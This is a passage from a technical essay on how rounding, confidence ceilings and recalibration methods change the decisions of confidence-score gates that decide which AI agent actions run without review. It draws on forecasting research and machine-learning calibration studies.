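Rounding can raise or lower a score, so it can make a gate wrongly allow an action or wrongly block one. Rounding to two decimals leaves the log unchanged. Rounding to the nearest 0.05 turns 0.99 into 1.00 but merges no distinct scores, so the gate at 0.980 still gains 98.

The result of rounding to one decimal place depends on the software. Python's built-in function rounds 0.95 to 0.9, because the computer stores 0.95 as a slightly smaller number. NumPy, a widely used numerical library, multiplies by ten before rounding and returns 1.0. Both round 0.99 to 1.0. With Python's built-in function, the gate at 0.980 accepts the same 200 actions as before, for a gain of 98. With NumPy, it accepts all 500, for a loss of 367.

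The comparison sign can also matter. If scores are capped at 0.90, a gate that requires a score above 0.90, rather than at least 0.90, lets nothing through. An auditor should test both kinds of comparison with a score exactly equal to the threshold.

### What rounding costs human and weather forecasters

Weather services often round probabilities before publishing them. In *How much does simplification of probability forecasts reduce forecast quality?*, Doblas-Reyes, Coelho and Stephenson (2008) measured the loss in quality using seasonal forecasts from the European weather centre. The centre runs its model several times from slightly different starting conditions and uses the share of runs in which an event occurs as its probability. With 11 runs, there are 12 possible values. Agreement among samples from a language model works the same way.

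Doblas-Reyes and colleagues used forecasts, made each May from 1981 to 2005, of the probability that the tropical summer would be among the warmest third. They sorted the probabilities into two to twelve categories and replaced each probability with its category's average. The original probabilities had a small but statistically significant Brier skill score (the improvement over the base-rate forecast) of 0.109. Grouping them lowered the score by up to 57%, with a loss of about 17% for five categories and 56% for two. With fewer than seven categories, the score was no longer distinguishable from zero.

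Most of the loss came from resolution, which fell by up to 36%. The skill score, which is resolution minus the reliability term, divided by the uncertainty term, fell by a larger percentage. These forecasts were overconfident, so the reliability term already offset part of their resolution and left a small difference. The reliability term changed little, so the drop in resolution reduced that difference by almost the same amount, which was a larger share of it.

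The value assigned to each category also affected the result. When Doblas-Reyes and colleagues used the centre of each category instead of the average forecast in it, the skill score was better than with the full set of probabilities. The centres were less extreme than the averages, so using them recalibrated overconfident forecasts. Resolution was the same with either choice. Rounded confidence scores can therefore get a better Brier score than the raw ones while containing less information, which could easily mislead an auditor.

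At the time, the European centre published its seasonal maps in seven categories, although its 41 operational runs could produce 42 different probabilities. Doblas-Reyes and colleagues recommend that forecasters report the quality of the probabilities users receive. For a gate, this means auditing the score at the line of code that compares it with the threshold, after every clamp and rounding step.

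*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) studied the same question with human forecasters. US intelligence analysts usually express probability in words, partly because many people doubt that anyone can judge world politics more precisely. The study analyzed 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers in the Good Judgment Project. Between 2011 and 2015, they answered 380 questions about events such as elections and nuclear tests.

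Friedman and colleagues divided the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins, moved each forecast to the midpoint of its bin, and measured how much the Brier score worsened. Two bins correspond to phrases like "we judge", three to low, moderate and high confidence, and seven to a scale of words such as "unlikely". The table gives the average increase in the Brier score per question, with the median in brackets:

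| Forecasters | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15% (9.9%) |
| Trained groups | 3.3% (2.4%) | 18% (11%) | 49% (30%) |
| Superforecasters | 40% (10%) | 236% (55%) | 562% (142%) |
| All forecasters | 1.9% (1.2%) | 12% (7.3%) | 31% (22%) |

The superforecasters, whom the project chose each year as the top 2% of performers, lost by far the most accuracy. Their percentage losses are so large partly because their original errors were tiny. A forecast of 0.98 for an event that happens has a squared error of 0.0004. Rounding it to 0.75, the midpoint of the upper of two bins, raises the error to 0.0625, 156 times as much.

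Some of this loss is a shift in the numbers that recalibration could reverse, so the loss overstates how much information was lost. But Friedman and colleagues got similar results when they used each bin's average forecast instead of its midpoint, so the basic finding doesn't depend on the midpoints.

They also looked for the smallest number of bins at which rounding no longer made a forecaster's typical score significantly worse. The average for superforecasters was 11.3 bins. People who had answered more questions tended to need more bins, but this may be partly because a larger sample makes small losses easier to detect. For a gate, too, a short log can hide the harm from rounding, and rounding can do more harm when the original score is better.

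### Language model scores that are already coarse

Many language model scores have few distinct values even before a developer rounds them. Sun and colleagues tested 25 combinations of model and dataset, all with yes/no questions, and found that stated confidence had between one and 13 levels at which an operator could set a threshold.

The scores mostly ranked cases well, and those from the stronger models ranked them very well. But there is usually no threshold that would let an operator automate just the most confident 70% of cases. GPT-4o-mini gave only two different confidence scores on one dataset, so its gate could accept every case, only those with the higher score, or none.

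Token probabilities, available for two of the models, had the opposite problem. They took many different values, but most were so close to 1 that rounding to four decimals merged many of them. Temperature scaling before rounding spread them out. For example, 0.99996 and 0.999996 both round to 1.0000, but scaling them first with a constant of 4 gives 0.9263 and 0.9572. Scaling after rounding would not separate them, because both would already be 1.

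The effect on a gate can be large. Sun and colleagues compared the scores with a fixed set of 200 evenly spaced thresholds and allowed at most 5% errors among accepted cases. GPT-4o-mini's coverage was between 0% and 5% before scaling, depending on the dataset, and between 63% and 75% after. Scaling didn't change the ranking, so a gate that stored exact scores and could place its threshold anywhere would have gained no coverage. The gain came from moving the scores to where the fixed thresholds could separate them.

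Sun and colleagues found that asking for three decimals made the ranking worse wherever they tried it, sometimes severely. The area under the precision-recall curve, one measure of ranking, fell from 0.936 to 0.580 for GPT-4o-mini on biomedical questions. Adding random noise to stated confidence also creates many distinct values, but it left coverage unchanged in 17 of 18 combinations.

Asking the model ten different questions about each case and combining the answers with fitted weights raised the median number of usable levels from six to 228. It also cut the share of cases on the most common level from 58% to 3%. But this takes ten calls per case, and it didn't reliably improve the trade-off between errors and coverage. Plain stated confidence did better in 12 of the 25 combinations, and the combined score did better in 10. The combined score was more likely to worsen the trade-off for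 strong models. An operator should therefore make the extra calls only if the existing thresholds are too far apart for the job.

Results from Alves and Vermeersch suggest that granularity can matter a lot even when resolution is equal. Their language model judge and Laya, the small decision model, had the same resolution and similar AUROCs, but the judge used only 13 distinct values across 10,705 answers, while Laya's scores were continuous. At a 90% accuracy target, Laya automated 57.3% of the work and the judge 0.5%. The judge's coverage was also 0.5% at targets of 95% and 97%. With so few values, it had no threshold between one that accepted almost nothing and one that missed the 90% target, so the operator could not raise coverage without missing the target. Some of the difference between the two models may also come from how each ranked its top answers.

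Changing the scale in the prompt also changes how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers.

They then tried other scales and measured metacognitive efficiency, which compares how well confidence separates right from wrong with how well the model does the task itself. A value of 1 means that the confidence captures all the information available from the task. Here are the results for two of the models:

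| Scale | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 0 to 20 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 60 to 100 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

Among the scales starting at zero, 0 to 5 was the worst for every model and 0 to 20 was the best. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 did even more harm. The models crowded their answers closer to the top instead of spreading them over the new range. A developer who wants to display scores between 60 and 100 should therefore ask for confidence on a full scale and convert it afterward.

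Some small models give nearly all their stated confidence scores at the top of the scale. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out that the order among cases is then lost when the model states the number. Removing a clamp from the code can't restore that order, so the developer needs a different score.

### Coarse scales in deployed systems

Coarse scales also appear in commercial products. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a plugin that uses five agents to review a proposed code change. The plugin scores each finding from 0 to 100 and by default posts only those at 80 or above. Its README, *code review*, gives five reference points for the score: 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. If the model uses only these five scores, the default gate posts findings scored 100 and drops those scored 75, which the README labels highly confident. Raising the threshold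 to 95 would then change nothing, but lowering it to 75 would add all the findings scored 75.

Microsoft's content filter rates the severity of harmful text from 0 to 7, but it can also merge these ratings into a trimmed scale of 0, 2, 4 and 6. According to Microsoft's *Harm categories in Azure AI Content Safety*, the trimmed scale turns 1 into 0, 3 into 2 and 5 into 4. A filter can block text at or above a chosen severity, whereas a confidence gate allows actions at or above a chosen confidence. If an operator sets the filter to block at 3 and then switches to the trimmed scale, text rated 3 becomes 2 and gets through. Lowering the threshold to 2 would catch that text, but it would also block milder text originally rated 2.

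Neither company documents how the coarse scale affects a gate's decisions. No developer of a deployed agent appears to have published measurements from before and after adding a confidence ceiling, so the evidence of harm comes from worked examples, forecasting and laboratory tests.

### Reasons to clamp anyway

A common reason to clamp is the logarithmic score, which gives each case a penalty of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. The penalty for an error is 4.6 at 0.99 confidence, 9.2 at 0.9999 and infinite at 1. A single infinite penalty makes the average over the whole log infinite. A ceiling of 0.99 limits the penalty for an error to 4.6 and adds at most about 0.01 to the penalty for each correct case.

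Lowering a score from 0.999 to 0.99 raises the log loss by 0.009 if the answer is correct and lowers it by 2.3 if it is wrong. A ceiling of 0.99 therefore improves the average loss on answers scored 0.999 if more than about 0.4% of them are wrong.

Forecasting platforms and researchers adjust probabilities to prevent extreme log scores. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the site adds a small constant to every probability curve that users submit for numerical questions. Friedman and colleagues changed forecasts of 0 and 1, which made up 19% of their data, to 0.01 and 0.99 when they computed log scores. They kept the original values for Brier scores, where no penalty can exceed 1.

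None of this requires clamping the score that a gate uses. A gate compares a score with a threshold and never takes its logarithm, so the developer can clamp a copy for the evaluation. For yes/no outcomes, a formula similar to the constant that Metaculus adds also avoids infinite penalties without creating ties:

$$s' = 0.98\,s + 0.01$$

This keeps every score between 0.01 and 0.99. Scores of 0.95 and 0.99 become 0.941 and 0.980, so they stay distinct. A gate that used the new scores would need its threshold moved by the same formula, from 0.980 to 0.970.

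A better argument for clamping the gate's own score is that extreme scores may be overconfident. In Dai and Wang's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those were correct. The tournament data also give this argument some support. When Friedman and colleagues rounded only forecasts below about 0.15 or above about 0.85, using seven bins, the median Brier score for all forecasters improved by 0.5%, although the average worsened by 3.4%. Log scores improved by 7.5% at the median and 1.1% on average. The same rounding worsened superforecasters' median Brier score by 32%. So ordinary forecasters' extreme forecasts were often too extreme, but those of the best forecasters contained information that rounding removed.

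Even when distrust of high scores is justified, a ceiling is a crude correction. Capping Gemini's scores at 0.95 would leave confidence about 16 points too high on answers stated at 100%, while recalibration would lower it to 0.79. A ceiling also gives all the scores above it the same value, even if their accuracies differ, which recalibration can avoid.

### Testing whether extreme scores can be trusted

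An auditor can test a proposed ceiling by checking whether accuracy still rises with the raw score above it. The auditor splits all labelled cases with raw scores above the ceiling into two groups, at a score chosen before looking at the outcomes, and compares the groups' accuracies. The gate's threshold is a natural dividing point if it lies above the ceiling.

Testing a ceiling of 0.90 on the log means comparing the 300 actions scored 0.95, which contain 15 errors, with the 200 scored 0.99, which contain two. When the 17 errors are shuffled among all 500 actions, as in the earlier check for spurious resolution, the 200 actions scored 0.99 get two or fewer only about 1% of the time. The higher score therefore probably indicates higher accuracy, and the ceiling would discard useful information.

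Even if the shuffles often produce a difference as large as the real one, the ceiling may still be unsafe, because the sample may be too small to detect a problem. An auditor needs about 285 labelled cases in each part for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 95% and 99% accuracy, using a two-sided test at the usual 5% level. Distinguishing 99% from 99.9% takes about 1,060 in each.

A strict gate may need many more labels than the operator has. Keeping the scores distinct and setting a cautious threshold is then safer, because the operator can add a ceiling later but can't recover a raw score that the system never stored.

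### Keeping the raw score

A developer may still want a ceiling on the score people see, for instance because a reviewer who reads "100%" might skip the check. The system can then keep separate fields for the raw, recalibrated and displayed scores. The gate should read the recalibrated score at full precision, while the interface can show any score over 95% as "above 95%". Any recalibration has to come before the clamp, and the system should never use the displayed score to make a decision.

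This mistake is easy to make in review queues. Suppose reviewers can check 700 of the log's 1,000 actions. After checking the actions scored 0.60 and 0.80, they have time for 200 more. If they sort the queue by raw score, these 200 come from the 0.95 group and contain about ten errors. If they sort it by a displayed score with a ceiling of 0.90, the remaining 500 actions all tie at 0.90, so the 200 come from the whole group and contain about seven errors.

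The error from a ceiling grows much larger when scores are multiplied. If an agent's plan has ten steps, each with a 0.99 chance of success, and the steps fail independently, the whole plan has a 0.904 chance of success. If a ceiling cuts each step's score to 0.90, the product is 0.349. A program that multiplies the displayed scores would reject a plan that would probably succeed.

An auditor can test the separation between fields by replaying past cases with the display ceiling on and then off. The gate's decisions, the order of the review queue and any combined scores should be identical in both runs. If any of them change, some part of the system is reading the clamped value.

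## Checking temperature scaling and other recalibration

A clamp always merges some scores into the same value. Recalibration usually keeps different scores distinct, so anyone who knows the mapping can reverse it, and a gate can make the same decisions as before if its threshold is converted the same way. But some kinds of recalibration merge scores or change their order, and others add information the original score lacked.

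### Two meanings of temperature

Most language model interfaces have a sampling temperature setting, which is different from temperature scaling, although both divide logits by a number. As the model writes, the software divides the logits of the possible next tokens by the sampling temperature before drawing one. A low setting makes the model pick its most likely token almost every time, while a high setting makes unlikely tokens more common. Changing this setting changes the answers and therefore the base rate. Raising it also makes samples agree less often.

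Temperature scaling adjusts the confidence score after the model has produced an answer, without changing the answer. A developer fits the constant T on labelled cases, usually by minimising the average logarithmic score. A developer who fits T = 2 and then sets the sampling temperature to 2 will make the answers more erratic without calibrating the scores. Software may report token probabilities after applying the sampling temperature, so developers should record in the log whether the probabilities are from before or after that step.

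### A single yes/no score

For a score that estimates the chance that one action is correct, temperature scaling raises the odds to the power 1/T:

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/T}$$

A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them away from it. With T = 2, the odds become their square root. A score of 0.80 has odds of 4, which become 2, so the new score is 0.67. Here is the log of 1,000 actions:

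| Score | After T = 2 | Actions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.55 | 200 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.67 | 300 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 300 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 200 | 0.99 |

The map is strictly increasing, so resolution stays at 0.0201 and AUROC at 0.787, as they do when every score is halved. Only calibration gets worse, which raises the ECE from 0 to 0.107 and the Brier score from 0.1122 to 0.1250.

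The highest score is now 0.91, so a gate left at 0.98 lets nothing through and the gain of 98 disappears. A ceiling of 0.90 had the same effect, but this time the operator can undo it by putting the threshold through the same formula. That changes the threshold's odds from 49 to 7, or a probability of 0.875. A gate set there passes the same 200 actions as before.

T = 2 does harm here only because the log was already calibrated. It would be the right constant for a model that scored the same four groups 0.692, 0.941, 0.9972 and 0.9999, because it would map those scores to 0.60, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.99. With the raw scores, a gate at 0.98 would accept the top two groups and lose 367. With the scaled scores, the same gate would accept only the top group and gain 98.

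Recalibration corrects the scores, so a threshold that someone picked by looking at past raw scores has to change with them. A threshold computed from how bad each kind of error would be should stay the same, because it refers to true probabilities.

One possible mistake is to apply the correction twice, once in the software that serves the model and once in the gate. On the calibrated log, the gate at 0.98 still makes the right decisions if the extra T is between about 0.76 and 1.18. Above that range, it blocks everything and forgoes 98. Below it, the group with 95% accuracy also passes, and the gate loses 367.

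### Platt scaling and its slope

Temperature scaling has only one constant, T, so it can't correct every error. Whatever the value of T, a score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 and no other score crosses it. If actions scored 0.70 are correct only 40% of the time, temperature scaling can lower their scores close to 0.5 but not below it. It also leaves a score of exactly 1 unchanged, because the odds are infinite, and some models state 100% confidence for most of their answers. Capping scores at 0.99 first avoids this problem, but it gives answers stated at 99% and 100% the same score.

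Platt scaling has two constants, a slope $a$ and an offset $b$, which act on the logarithm of the odds:

$$\ln\frac{s'}{1-s'} = a\,\ln\frac{s}{1-s} + b$$

Temperature scaling is the special case with $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$. The offset $b$ corrects scores that are all too high or all too low. For example, the hidden-state predictor that Alves and Vermeersch trained gave scores that were too low, because the weights they used in training cut the odds to about a third of their correct value. An offset of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, would undo that. Temperature scaling could not, because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, and an answer with that score had a 75% chance of being correct.

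With a positive slope, Platt scaling is strictly increasing, so it preserves the order, the groups and the resolution. A slope of zero gives every action the same score and removes all the resolution. A fit will almost never produce exactly zero, but a slope close to zero has a similar effect if the system rounds afterward. With a slope of 0.01 and an offset that matches the log's base rate, the four scores fall between 0.843 and 0.850. Rounding to two decimals then leaves only two values, 0.84 and 0.85.

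A negative slope reverses the order of the scores. Resolution stays the same, while AUROC becomes 1 minus its old value. This corrects a raw score that runs backwards. For the version of the log with reversed scores, a slope of −1 restores the original exactly. But when a score contains very little information, a small fitting sample can produce a negative slope by chance, and the map then wrongly reverses the order of future cases. An auditor should check the fitted slope first.

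Even a strictly increasing map can create ties when a computer rounds the results. In 32-bit arithmetic, temperature scaling with T = 0.25 turns confidences of 0.99 and 0.999 into exactly 1.

### Re-ranking with three or more options

A gate's score often comes from a choice among several options, such as which tool to call. The model has a logit $z_j$ for each option, and the gate uses the probability of the top one, $z_*$. After temperature scaling, this probability is

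$$s = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq *} e^{-(z_*-z_j)/T}}$$

The score now depends on the gap to every other option, and T controls how much the distant ones count. The order between two inputs can therefore change. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give an example with three options:

| Logits | Score at T = 1 | Score at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|
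| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

In the first input, the logits of two other options are the same moderate amount below the top one. In the second, one option is almost level with the top and the other is far below. At a low T, the score depends mostly on the closest option, so the first input scores higher. Raising T gives more weight to how many options are reasonably close to the top, and above a T of about 1.7 the second input scores higher. A T near zero ranks inputs by the gap between their top two logits, and a very large T ranks them by the gap between the top logit and the average of all of them.

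Rabanser and Papernot argue that swaps are very rare because two inputs have equal scores only at isolated temperatures, and only if their logits are finely tuned. I don't think this follows, because a pair changes order if its scores cross at any temperature between 1 and the fitted T.

 

With many options, enough pairs can cross to change the AUROC noticeably, as experiments on image classifiers show.

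To calibrate without re-ranking, a developer can compute the top probability first and then scale it as a single yes/no score. With T = 3, this changes 0.576 and 0.512 to 0.526 and 0.504, which keeps their original order. When a developer asks a model whether its answer is true, the probability of the token "True" behaves as a yes/no score only if the developer compares it with "False" alone, since the vocabulary contains many thousands of other tokens.

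### Rescaling token probabilities before multiplying them

Some systems score an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If the developer applies temperature scaling to each token first, the order of whole answers can change even when each token had only one alternative. Here are three invented answers of that kind:

| Answer | Token probabilities | Product | Product after T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
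| A | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.810 | 0.563 |
| B | 0.99, 0.80 | 0.792 | 0.606 |
| C | 0.98, ten times | 0.817 | 0.263 |

C falls from first place to last because scaling lowers the probability of each of its ten tokens, and multiplying them compounds the reductions. A and B swap because the product after scaling depends on how the uncertainty is spread over the tokens. The geometric mean removes the effect of length, so C stays first, but A and B still swap.

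Changing the threshold can't restore the old decisions here, because the cases are now ranked in a different order. The new order could be better or worse, and finding out which requires labelled cases. A developer who only wants to correct the numbers should combine the token probabilities first and then recalibrate the result.

### Ties from isotonic regression and histogram binning

Isotonic regression, which CORP uses to choose its groups, can also serve as a recalibration map. The fitted accuracy never falls as the score rises, but it can stay flat, and all scores on a flat stretch get the same new value. Rabanser and Papernot describe isotonic regression as preserving the order of scores, but it does so only where the map rises.

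Flat stretches are common when the fitting sample is small. Suppose an operator fits the map on 100 actions from the same source as the log, with 30 scored 0.95 and 20 scored 0.99. The true accuracies are 95% and 99%, but in about 28% of such samples the higher group will, by chance, be no more accurate than the lower one, and the map will give both the same score. In most of those samples neither group contains an error, so that score is 1. A gate at 0.98 would then accept all 500 actions in the full log that were originally scored 0.95 or 0.99, and lose 367.

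Histogram binning sorts scores into bins and replaces each score with the accuracy of its bin. With ten equal bins, it gives the log's top two groups the same score of 0.966, and the gate at 0.98 blocks both. In the log with the hidden clamp, it gives 900 of the 1,000 actions the same score. This removes 53% of the resolution, as much as the ceiling of 0.95 did, while the ECE on the fitting data falls to zero. Binning can also reverse the order between bins if a higher bin has lower accuracy.

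Rabanser and Papernot advise against histogram binning for gates, citing a 2024 study by Le-Coz and colleagues in which it consistently lowered AUROC. Vector scaling, which gives each class its own multiplier, also caused losses in that study.

Rabanser and Papernot suggest breaking any remaining ties by adding a little random noise to the scores. Adding a tiny multiple of the raw score is better, because it breaks ties in the original order instead of at random. Breaking ties helps a review queue but not a gate with a cost-based threshold, since the tied cases still have almost the same value and end up on the same side of the threshold.

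### Separate maps for separate sources

A map that uses only the score can never increase resolution, but one that also uses the source of the score can. Suppose two models each propose 500 actions and score all of them 0.90. The first model is right 95% of the time and the second 70%. If an error costs nine times as much as a success gains, the threshold is 0.90:

| Recalibration | New scores | Actions accepted | Net gain |
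|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 and 0.90 | 1,000 | −750 |
| One shared map | 0.825 and 0.825 | 0 | 0 |
| One map per model | 0.95 and 0.70 | 500 | 250 |

The shared map corrects the average and prevents the loss, but it adds no resolution because all the actions still have the same score. Separate maps split one group into two, which adds 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.70)², or 0.0156, to the pooled resolution, by the merging formula in reverse. If the weaker model supplied only a tenth of the actions, the increase would be 0.0056.

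The extra information is the identity of the model. Within each model's actions, the score still doesn't distinguish correct actions from incorrect ones. An auditor who sees pooled resolution rise after recalibration should therefore also compute resolution for each model.

Fitting a separate map for each source takes more labels. If two sources are both 82.5% accurate and the developer fits each map on 50 cases, the fitted values will typically differ by several percentage points by chance. These differences then re-rank cases, which is probably what happened when Hedna and colleagues fitted a separate map for each random fold of their data. Platt scaling with a shared slope and a separate offset for each source needs fewer labels, because each source adds only one constant.

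*Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) stresses in its formal definition that whether a score is calibrated depends on how one groups the cases. The shared score of 0.825 is calibrated over all 1,000 actions, but it is too low for one model and too high for the other.

Kubaty and colleagues study networks with extra classifiers at intermediate layers. The network saves computation by stopping as soon as one of these is confident enough. They show that calibrating each classifier isn't sufficient for good stopping decisions, because low confidence doesn't mean that further computation will help. If no later layer can get the answer right, continuing after a calibrated low score wastes computation. A gate that passes doubtful cases to a larger model has the same problem. If two actions both score 0.40 but the larger model can fix only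 one, the gate should handle them differently, but recalibrating the first model's score would still give both actions the same value.

### Experiments on recalibration and rejection

Rabanser and Papernot measure how far a gate falls short of a perfect ranking, which would accept every correct case before any incorrect one. If a fraction $\bar a$ of all cases are correct, a perfect ranking has an accepted accuracy of 1 up to a coverage of $\bar a$, and of $\bar a/c$ at any higher coverage $c$. The selective-classification gap is the perfect ranking's accepted accuracy minus the gate's at the same coverage.

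For the log of 1,000 actions, the gap is 0.010 at 20% coverage, 0.034 at 50% and 0.096 at 80%. It is zero at 100% because the gate accepts every action. Applying T = 2 changes none of these figures, since the gate still accepts the same actions at each coverage.

They bound the gap by a sum of several terms, including noise in the outcomes, the limits of the model and errors in the ranking. Recalibration with a strictly increasing map does not change the ranking errors. To test this, they trained three image classifiers of different sizes on pictures from 100 classes. Temperature scaling consistently reduced the ECE but left the gap largely unchanged, even though it can change the ranking when there are that many classes. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most.

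A smaller test on language models gave similar results. Rabanser and Papernot tested Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions, using the probability of the first answer token as the score. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE without narrowing the gap, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies improved both. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the average gap over all coverages was also smaller for the version with 12 billion parameters (0.082) than for this one (0.107).

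In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) tested temperature scaling on a model that marks blood vessels in photographs of the retina and passes doubtful pixels to a person. Maganti measured doubt in two ways, as disagreement among 30 runs with parts of the network randomly switched off and as disagreement among the model's predictions for six flipped or rotated copies of the image.

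| Source of doubt | Fitted T | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC for errors, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 random runs | 1.20 | 0.035 | 0.043 | 0.722 |
| Six copies of the image | 1.35 | 0.035 | 0.039 | 0.881 |

Maganti concludes correctly that calibration and the quality of rejection are separate properties, but the unchanged AUROCs are weak evidence for this. The gate ranked pixels by disagreement, and the scaling changed only the final probabilities, so the ranking could not have changed. The rise in ECE is more informative. Fitting T minimises the logarithmic score on one set of images, which does not guarantee a lower ECE on another, especially when the ECE is already low.

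One of Maganti's rejection rules does use the probability. It multiplies the disagreement by a factor that shrinks as the probability $p$ moves away from 0.5:

$$\text{doubt} = \text{disagreement} \times (1 - 2\,|p - 0.5|)$$

Temperature scaling can change the order in which pixels go to a person under this rule. For example, suppose one pixel has a disagreement of 0.02 and a probability of 0.60, and another has a disagreement of 0.05 and a probability of 0.85. Their doubt scores are 0.016 and 0.015, so the first pixel goes first. After scaling with T = 2, the scores are 0.018 and 0.030, so the second goes first. Maganti found that such effects were small in practice. Still, a developer who combines a recalibrated score with any other number should check the order that the combined score produces.

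### Why studies disagree about temperature scaling

Studies of image classifiers seem to disagree about whether recalibration helps with rejecting errors. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) found that most calibration methods are useless or harmful for this purpose. A follow-up, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), reports the same for many popular methods, including some that only adjust a finished model's scores. But *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) found that temperature scaling usually improved AUROC across 523 classifiers.

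The largest losses Zhu and colleagues report come from methods that change how the model learns. Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, and label smoothing trains it towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct class. For one network with ten classes, the AUROC was 0.908 with ordinary training, 0.869 with mixup and 0.819 with label smoothing, although mixup reduced the ECE from 0.041 to 0.030. Both methods lowered confidence in correct answers so much that it overlapped more with confidence in wrong ones. Neither method remaps a finished score, so these results are not evidence about recalibration.

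Zhu and colleagues also tested temperature scaling, and its effects were much smaller. It made rejection slightly worse when they fitted T on separate validation data, and improved it negligibly when they chose the best T on the test data.

The rest of the disagreement probably comes from the direction of the correction. Galil and colleagues found that models with a fitted T below 1, meaning they were underconfident, tended to gain AUROC, while those with a T above 1 tended to lose it. Zhu and colleagues describe modern networks as generally overconfident, which implies a T above 1 and, if Galil's pattern holds, a small loss of AUROC. They don't report their fitted temperatures, so this explanation is likely but unproven.

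A later study of 84 classifiers supports it. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, wanted to know why some accurate models were so bad at detecting their own mistakes. They measured ranking error on a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one:

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability, T = 1 | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| T fitted for calibration | 0.351 | 0.185 |
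| T chosen for the best ranking | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Gap between the top two logits | 0.194 | 0.205 |

The first model was underconfident, which can happen when a model gives too much probability to the least likely of its 1,000 classes. A low T makes those classes count for less, and the gap between the top two logits doesn't depend on them, which is why the last two rows are almost equal for this model. VGG16's top probability already ranked its answers well, so scaling had nothing to fix. Cattelan and Silva suspect that mixup and label smoothing cause the underconfidence. If they are right, the training methods that Zhu and colleagues found harmful may produce the models that temperature scaling helps.

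*Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that raising T lowered the average AUROC of ten small networks, each with ten classes, from 0.841 at T = 1 to 0.830 at T = 2 and 0.784 at T = 30. The score was the difference between the top two probabilities rather than the top probability, so the result supports Galil's pattern only indirectly. It does show that re-ranking affects more than a handful of unusual inputs.

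Temperature scaling can't change the AUROC of a single yes/no score. It can when a model chooses among several options, and the temperature that gives the best calibration may not give the best ranking, as EfficientNet-V2-XL shows. A developer can first choose the temperature that gives the best ranking, then correct the resulting top probability with Platt scaling.

### Effects of each map

The table assumes exact arithmetic. "Moves" means that the scores shift relative to a fixed threshold, and that applying the same map to the threshold restores the old decisions.

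| Map | Order | New ties | Resolution | Gate with a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, one yes/no score | Kept | None | Unchanged | Moves |
| Platt scaling, positive slope | Kept | None | Unchanged | Moves |
| Platt scaling, zero slope | Lost | All cases | Falls to zero | Accepts everything or nothing |
| Platt scaling, negative slope | Reversed | None | Unchanged | May accept the cases it used to block |
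| Temperature scaling, three or more options | Can change | Rare | Can rise or fall | Needs a new check on labelled cases |
| Token probabilities scaled, then multiplied | Can change | Rare | Can rise or fall | Needs a new check on labelled cases |
| Isotonic regression | Never reversed | On flat stretches | Unchanged or lower | May accept or block a tied group as a whole |
| Histogram binning | Lost within bins, can reverse between them | Within every bin | Unchanged or lower | Accepts or blocks whole bins |
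| Separate increasing maps per source | Kept within a source, can change between sources | Possible between sources | Rises if equal scores meant different accuracies | Changes by source |

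## Setting the threshold

The cost formula gives the right threshold only if the scores are accurate probabilities. An operator with labelled cases can avoid that assumption by trying every available threshold on them and checking what each would have let through. The main limit is then the number of labelled cases, because strict gates need many.

### Choosing a threshold from past cases

The operator first fixes every step between the agent's proposal and the gate's decision, including the model version, the prompt, the sampling settings, and any recalibration or rounding. Changing one of these later can shift the scores, so the old threshold may no longer fit.

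Some confidence scores change even when nobody edits the code. In *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025) convert an answer's probability into a confidence score by giving the least probable 2% of answers a 0 and the most probable answer a 1. They take both ends of this scale from the answers they are evaluating, so the same answer would get a different score in another set. A gate therefore needs a scale whose ends stay the same for every set of answers.

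The operator then decides whether the gate should keep errors under a set limit or strike the best balance of costs. In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) express costs as the dollar amounts an organisation would pay to avoid one error or one unanswered query. For medical diagnosis, they multiply a typical malpractice payout of $500,000 by a 1 in 1,500 chance that a diagnostic error leads to a lawsuit, which gives $333 per error. Elsewhere in the same passage, they put the figure at about $1,000. If a review costs $5, these figures give thresholds of 0.985 and 0.995, and the lower threshold allows three times as many errors. Neither figure includes harm to patients who don't sue.

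The next step is to list the results at every distinct score on held-out cases, meaning labelled cases that played no part in fitting the score. Here is the list for the log of 1,000 actions:

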